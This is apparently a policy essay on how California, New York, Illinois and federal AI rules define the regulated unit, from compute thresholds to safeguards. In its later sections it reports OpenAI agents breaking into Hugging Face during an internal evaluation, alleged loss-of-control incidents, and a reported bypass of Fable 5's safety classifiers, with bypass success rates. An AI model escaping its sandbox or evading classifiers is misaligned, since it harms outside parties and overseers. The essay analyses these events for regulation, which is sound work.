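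| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, above the computing line | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Not on the list, read literally | Unclear |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake. The bill's figures of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million imply a price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, so $10 million would buy 10^25 FLOP. The third category would then cover only fine-tuning that used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the property company fine-tuned a covered model with a trillion weights on its 20,000 letters to tenants. By the formula that the European Commission accepts, this would use about 6 × 10^19 FLOP and cost $60. Read literally, the list covered an unmodified copy of the model but not the fine-tuned copy. A court might have decided that the fourth category covered the fine-tuned copy once the company connected it to other software.

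The dollar figures also meant that the compute needed for coverage would change with the price of computing. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million and the price then halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered.

### What the original developer owed

The original developer had to take reasonable care over derivatives but did not have to guarantee their safety. Before training, it had to write a safety protocol that explained how its tests would assess later modifications. The bill's definition of modifications included fine-tuning at any cost, so the gap in the list of derivatives mattered less here. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable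 risk that the model or a derivative would cause such a harm.

SB 1047 was not approval regulation, because no official would have decided in advance whether a model could be released. The state's Attorney General could have sued afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

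Some duties applied only to the derivatives a developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut these down and to report incidents involving them within 72 hours. If it had already filed a compliance statement for the original model, it did not have to file another for a derivative. But the bill voided contract terms that would pass the developer's liability to customers, as the full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows.

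Open-model developers objected to being held responsible for copies of their models that they could not monitor or recall. Limiting the shutdown duty met part of that objection, but the duty of care still covered copies outside the developer's control. An open-model developer would have had to meet that duty before release. If its tests showed that cheap fine-tuning let the model give competent advice on biological weapons, it would probably have had to keep the weights private. People who thought tests would soon show such results saw this restriction as the purpose of the bill, while those who didn't saw it as a threat to open models in general.

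Supporters replied that the bill would bind very few firms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that it was aimed at those who spent $100 million or more on training a model, or $10 million or more on fine-tuning one, and at operators of very large computing clusters. This was right about who had duties, but it did not address the worry that small firms could lose access to open models if large developers stopped publishing them for fear of what others might do with them.

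Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

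### How SB 53 counts computing

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 pointed towards regulating uses, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and applies whatever the model is used for. In the intervening year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) had outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check that evidence. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's rules on safety procedures before training, annual audits and shutdown.

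SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no cost threshold. The count includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning before release. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the law does not cover the model. If a later update uses 2 × 10^25 more, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model. The update would also be part of the same model under the EU rules, so both laws count the compute from a developer's own updates toward the model's total.

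The result changes if another firm does the last round of training. SB 53 places duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a frontier model. If one firm trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is past the threshold. On the most natural reading, though, neither firm is a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on the model. A firm that heavily fine-tunes a model already past the threshold is also not covered, unless it uses more than 10^26 FLOP of its own. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's category of derivatives.

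The total also depends on what a developer counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including discarded training branches and the larger models used as teachers for smaller ones. It warns that leaving out discarded work, or counting only the final run, would let developers hide much of the development process. SB 53's definition mentions neither teacher models nor discarded branches.

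### A substantially modified model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can serve as the report. The duty is only to disclose, and since a company may publish on the day of release, outsiders may have no time to examine the model before customers start using it.

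The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, so each company sets its own test for what counts as a new product. OpenAI could count only changes in measured dangerous abilities, while another company could count every change to the weights. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework or otherwise explain how they interpret the phrase.

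Even the word "model" is unclear in SB 53, which defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. This is very close to the EU's definition of an AI system. Sun and colleagues would put the prompts, tools and interface outside the model, but under SB 53's wording a company could reasonably argue either way about whether new scaffolding modifies the model. Scaffolding could make a large difference to performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

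### Duties that follow the company

Other parts of SB 53 avoid this problem because they don't depend on a change to any model. The framework applies to all of a large developer's frontier models. It covers how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

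The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A rule that covered only products for sale would miss this risk, which Carpenter and Ezell also raise. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies will have to file these summaries even when nothing has changed, and that the filings could become a formality. This is a drawback, but with a regular schedule the regulator does not have to rely on companies to recognise an important change.

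The company must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, in that loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and that September Newsom asked experts to consider extending the definition to such incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

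### SB 53 in its first year

Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its incident reporting system and offered only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The article advised company lawyers to decide for themselves what "discover" means, because the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident and the law doesn't define the word.

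In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treated as open such basic questions as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The report supports the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, but says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Some contributors have since moved to organizations involved with the law, one to the Office of Emergency Services and Cuéllar to Anthropic.

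ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher, arguing that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and so will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The problem is worse for the duty to report on modified models, because when a company publishes no report on an updated model, an outsider can't tell whether it broke its own rule or correctly decided that the change was too small to require a report.

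By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including their thresholds. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the thresholds itself, but under SB 53 only the legislature can. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. It wants Congress to direct a federal centre to develop a definition based on capabilities, because state and foreign definitions may diverge.

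On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations of the experts he had convened in September. Under the recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, this power would not cover published model weights.

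If the legislature adopts the proposal for baseline standards, the state will probably have to decide which changes to a model require another assessment, a decision SB 53 left to companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version she signed covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to an alert published by JD Supra. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it has similar abilities.

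A computing threshold can miss a capable model made by distillation. If 10^18 FLOP costs $1, a distilled model that cost $6 million used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the 10^26 threshold. New York's original Act would have covered this model, but the Act as amended in March 2026 does not. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation rule and the cost test. The European Commission, by contrast, supports counting teacher models in the computing total.

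The loss is smaller than it appears because the original Act did not apply to everyone who distilled a model. It covered "large developers", which Cooley describes as those that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. A firm that had spent only $6 million, all of it on distilling another company's model, was therefore not covered. The rule would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies made from their own larger ones.

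The amendment also replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Act now copies much of SB 53 word for word, so having two state laws doesn't yet add a heavy burden for companies. Unlike either of these laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

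| Law | Regulated unit | Threshold | Trigger for a new duty | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The model for transparency reports, the company for the framework | More than 10^26 FLOP, including the developer's later training; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Release of a new or substantially modified model; a change to the framework; an incident | The company that trained the model |
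| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely as in California | The same computing and revenue lines, with no separate rule for distilled models | Largely as in California | The company that trained the model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company, for the audit | Developers of frontier models | The calendar, with an audit every year from 2028 | The developer, after an outside auditor has checked its compliance |

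An annual audit would reveal that a company had stopped following its own procedures, even if the company had never admitted to changing a model. How much the audit revealed would depend on the auditor. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The Californian experts suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

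Federal action could override all three laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's and California's as likely targets. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds broad agreement among governments on the outlines of regulation, but warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

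### The case for regulating the company

SB 53 uses both the model and the company to define what it regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and write the whole law around large AI developers. It would apply to companies based on a feature such as their yearly spending on AI research and development, so nobody would have to work out how much computing went into each model.

They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that it once worked well because regulators could track the resources a large pre-training run needs, and researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from its size. Officials therefore knew in advance which companies to watch. He saw growing evidence that this was ending, with serious consequences for rules that rely on compute. Developers can now improve a model through reinforcement learning,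 distillation or more computing for each answer. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but has no rule for distillation and leaves out the compute used to produce answers.

A rule that applies to the company doesn't need updating each time developers find another way to improve their models. It also removes a reason to manipulate definitions, since a company can't avoid its duties by calling a new model an update or by keeping a training run just below 10^26 FLOP. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had the same duties before and after each of GPT-4o's updates. The rule also covers what happens inside the company before release, including theft of weights and the use of AI to develop more AI.

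The choice of trigger affects which duties a developer has. Under SB 53, a hypothetical start-up that has raised $3 billion, earned $40 million last year, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but not a large one because its revenue is too low. It must publish a basic transparency report, but it doesn't have to follow a framework or summarise risk assessments. A test based on research spending would cover it from the start. Revenue is easier to check from ordinary accounts, but companies tend to earn it after the dangerous work has begun.

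Other proposals also focus on the company. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The organisation would enforce the rules itself, with appeals going to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. It could revise its definition of a modified model faster than a legislature could, but critics fear that the industry would control it.

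### What a company rule leaves out

A law limited to large developers does not cover the people who alter their models. The property company spends far too little to qualify, as do most of the people who post fine-tuned copies of Qwen. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to consider what such people might do. Under a pure company rule, the developer would have to do so only if its duties expressly included it.

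SB 53 also leaves out small developers. The California legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Leaving them out is a reasonable tradeoff while only a few rich companies can build the most dangerous models, but it becomes less reasonable as distillation and cheaper computing spread the same abilities to others. Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047 in his veto message.

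Laws also need to define a company's boundaries, since a developer could put a risky project into a subsidiary. But lawyers have long experience with this. SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, and SB 1047 would have let courts hold affiliates jointly liable if a group had structured itself to avoid responsibility.

Testing is a harder problem, because a test of the ability to help with a biological weapon has to be run on a specific AI system rather than on a company. Someone must choose the weights, tools, safeguards and instructions to test, and decide how long the result remains valid. Under SB 53 the company makes these choices, within a framework it wrote itself. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law requires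 a company's practices to be adequate to the risks.

The vehicle rules certify a manufacturer's update procedures as well as its cars. A state could similarly examine a developer's procedure for deciding when to retest a model, and inspect the records of the changes it decided not to retest. This would be only a partial remedy, because the regulator would still need an approved product to compare with those records, and none of the three states approves one.

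## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two products

No American state approves AI products before release, but in June 2026 the federal government forced two, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had built both on the same model but with different safeguards. Officials therefore had to decide, at least implicitly, whether they were regulating a model, a product or a set of safeguards.

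### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

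The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development would qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The framework isn't approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, since the order neither compels tests nor gives officials a veto. But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, so officials could still use powers they had under other laws.

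The order refers throughout to models. It doesn't mention the safeguards around them or specify what happens to a designation when the developer releases a later version, so the people who run the benchmark have to settle both points. If they test with the classifiers off, two products built on the same model get the same score. With the classifiers on, the product with stronger safeguards could score below the threshold while the other scores above it.

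### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the voluntary framework existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

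"The same underlying model" may not mean identical weights. Anthropic lists training the model to refuse dangerous requests among its defences for Fable 5, but doesn't say there whether Mythos 5 had the same training, and outsiders can't compare the weights.

On the afternoon of 12 June, after Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality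 in real time, and switched off both products for everyone.

| Date | Fable 5, with strong safeguards | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the general public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires an export licence; Anthropic withdraws it worldwide | The same |
| 26 June | Still restricted | Commerce drops the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
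| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to a set of American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

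### What Commerce restricted

The most literal definition of the regulated product is the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem.

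Commerce's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't refer to individual outputs. That makes it less likely that Commerce was restricting what the models write, on the theory that instructions for a cyberattack are themselves controlled technology.

Anthropic acted on the broadest interpretation, that letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order to suspend all foreign access, but the published sentence required a licence for exports. It is doubtful that the two are equivalent, since a customer who sends a prompt never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce treated remote use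 of software as outside export law in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. That argument would probably fail, according to *Harvard Law Review*, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt the version of a program that computers run, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it.

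The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument by extending Commerce's export controls to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending that summer. It would cover only access to items already subject to the export rules, so officials would still have to establish that a model is such an item.

The letter of 26 June is evidence that Commerce was not simply restricting weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. So for four days those partners could use Mythos 5, the less guarded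 product, while Fable 5 stayed restricted.

That makes sense if the danger depends on who can reach the model's most dangerous abilities, but not if it lies in the model itself. Commerce could control access to those abilities in Mythos 5 with a list of customers, but for a public product it had to rely on the classifiers. This interpretation also explains why the first letter covered Mythos 5, which had no such safeguards for users to get round. Export licences normally work this way, since they cover a transaction between a supplier and a recipient.

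### What Commerce cleared

Lutnick announced on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The announcement named the product but not a version or a classifier. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, and it could presumably impose another. It did not approve Fable 5 in the way the FDA approves a drug.

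In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". These promises appear in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Like California's duties, they bind the company, so they apply without anyone having to decide whether the next Fable is a new product.

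Anthropic claims more than Lutnick did about the technical review. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick's phrase about analysing Fable 5 is consistent with that but is not a finding about either classifier. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier is a less convincing explanation for the change of mind. The promises, or a wish on both sides to end the dispute, may have mattered as much.

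Suppose the clearance had been a formal approval. The table shows when Anthropic would have needed another, depending on what the first covered.

| What the approval covers | Anthropic loosens the classifier | Anthropic retrains the model and keeps the name | Anthropic sells the same model and classifier under a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No new approval | New approval | No new approval |
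| The product name | No new approval | No new approval | New approval |
| The weights with one version of the classifier | New approval | New approval | No new approval |

The change in the middle column is ordinary. Scripps News reported at the end of November that Anthropic had continued to update both Fable and Mythos. The change in the first column is also likely, because Anthropic has said it will refine the new classifier to block fewer legitimate requests.

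Customers also had to work out which of their systems used the restricted models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules in their own software. An alias is a label that points to whichever version a developer currently recommends, so a program can start using a restricted model without anyone at the company choosing it. If the property company had requested Anthropic's newest model by alias for its landlords' assistant, the assistant would have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost access three days later.

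### Approving the safeguards as well

A model as capable as Mythos 5 would presumably fail a test run with its classifiers off. A regulator would therefore have to use the last row of the table and decide what to do each time a safeguard changes.

Software could do some of that work with little human effort. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that no more than 1% of attempts with a known bypass technique succeed. By the approximation p = 3/n, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success for each technique. For 100 known techniques, that comes to 30,000 attempts for every new version of the classifier. The regulator would have to choose the pass mark carefully, because a classifier that stops exactly 99% of attempts would fail this test about 95% of the time.

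At that rate, someone who tries a technique 100 times against the classifier has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, and it monitors accounts for patterns of misuse, which repeated attempts might reveal. A regulator approving the product would therefore have to examine the monitoring too.

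New techniques are harder to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and expects people to find more bypasses. An approval that lapsed whenever somebody found one would not last long. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that might help to separate trivial findings from serious ones. It would score a bypass on four criteria:

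- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

A regulator could use such a scale to decide which discoveries should lead it to suspend an approval. The companies drafting the scale would then be helping to decide when their own products come off the market, so the regulator would want to set the cut-off itself. Scores on the first criterion also fall as ordinary models improve, because the same bypass gives an attacker less of an advantage, even if the product hasn't changed.

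Requiring approval for safeguard updates would also delay fixes. Commerce lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them, and in that time Anthropic had to build the classifier and get it through review. At that pace, a developer making one update at a time could make at most about 20 a year. Anthropic says it would start deploying a fix for the most severe kind of bypass as soon as it had confirmed the severity. If it had to wait for approval, the weakness would stay open longer.

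Drug rules let a manufacturer add a warning to a label at once and tell the FDA about it. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise, letting a developer tighten a classifier immediately and requiring permission only for loosening it. But it isn't always clear whether an update tightens or loosens a classifier. Retraining may make it better at catching one technique and worse at catching another, so the developer would need to rerun the whole collection of known attacks before calling the change an improvement.

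A definition of the product also has to address the fallback model. Fable 5 sometimes answers with Opus 4.8, so the product contains two language models, and replacing Opus 4.8 would change what some customers receive. If a clerk asks the landlords' assistant to fix the online rent portal's code, the classifier might mistakenly block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, which the property company may never have tested for that job.

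### Whether the government was right to act

The case for intervening starts from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed broadly, everyone would have that ability. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, that the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. On his account, which Rozenshtein sets out, the export letter was a reluctant last resort. The letter worked within hours because every copy that customers used ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or supplied through its partners.

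Anthropic disputes how serious the Amazon report's finding was. It says that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything in the report, and that withdrawing products over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases if it became the general standard. On 12 June it described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and on 30 June it added that Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit one of them. If Anthropic's own comparisons with other models are right, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies.

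The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It objects that nobody outside knows what made the models too dangerous to sell or safe enough to return, and that companies have no published standard, public reasons or route of appeal. The institute also dislikes FDA-style approval, but thinks it at least offers due process. Independent reporting supports the complaint about procedure. The letter gave no reasons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to.

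Cato's further claim, that companies which avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the company had refused a request to wait, according to the official whom Axios quoted. OpenAI agreed to a similar request that month and at first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, although Sam Altman complained about "the government picking the customers". Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but other developers will probably have noticed the difference.

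Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggests a modest step in that direction under existing law. Once Commerce has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the export control list, and every developer could then check its models against them. To do this, Commerce would have to define the unit it is regulating and say whether the features are those of the model alone or of the model with its classifiers.

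### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time at the start of August but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The criteria for which models the framework covers and the method of testing those models would go only to developers and researchers who need them, according to Axios reporting cited in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the document.

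The government could disclose whether it scores models with their safeguards on, and whether an update needs a new score, without revealing the test questions. It has good reasons to keep the questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and a detailed cyber benchmark might help attackers, but these reasons don't apply to the definition of what is being tested.

### Models that stay inside the company

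A rule about releases would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was running them in an internal evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's precautions by stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Once employees start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. On public release, the company adds protection against misuse by customers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the risk rises at the second stage because employees can connect an internal model to the company's code,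 its Slack messages and more of the internet. OpenAI also described a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

At these earlier stages the unit can hardly be one exact set of weights, because training constantly changes them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the nuclear and aviation industries use to show that an activity is acceptably safe. A safety case for a training run covers a process and the limits on it, so it can remain valid while the weights change. OpenAI decides for itself whether the argument is good enough, though it has given four outside evaluators access to unreleased models and, where an assessment needs them, to checkpoints (copies of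 the weights saved during training).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that the law should also cover models inside companies. He wants risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would carry out compulsory tests, and the state could block training or use if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The compulsory tests and veto would make this approval regulation in the full sense.

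Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, counted from the end of training. A law requiring such a wait would have to define when training ends, and when further training produces a new model and restarts the wait. Otherwise a company could use a checkpoint from the final week of training and argue that the wait had not begun.

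Another bill before Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban what Casar calls "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such a ban would apply to a system based on what it can do, regardless of its components, and someone would have to devise a test of whether humans can control it.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would measure ability mainly by perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is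 better. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also depends only on the weights. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, they have the same perplexity, which doesn't change when Anthropic loosens or switches off a classifier. When a model improves, OpenAI's rule would require the developer to prove that its safeguards work, but weakening them later would not cross any perplexity threshold.
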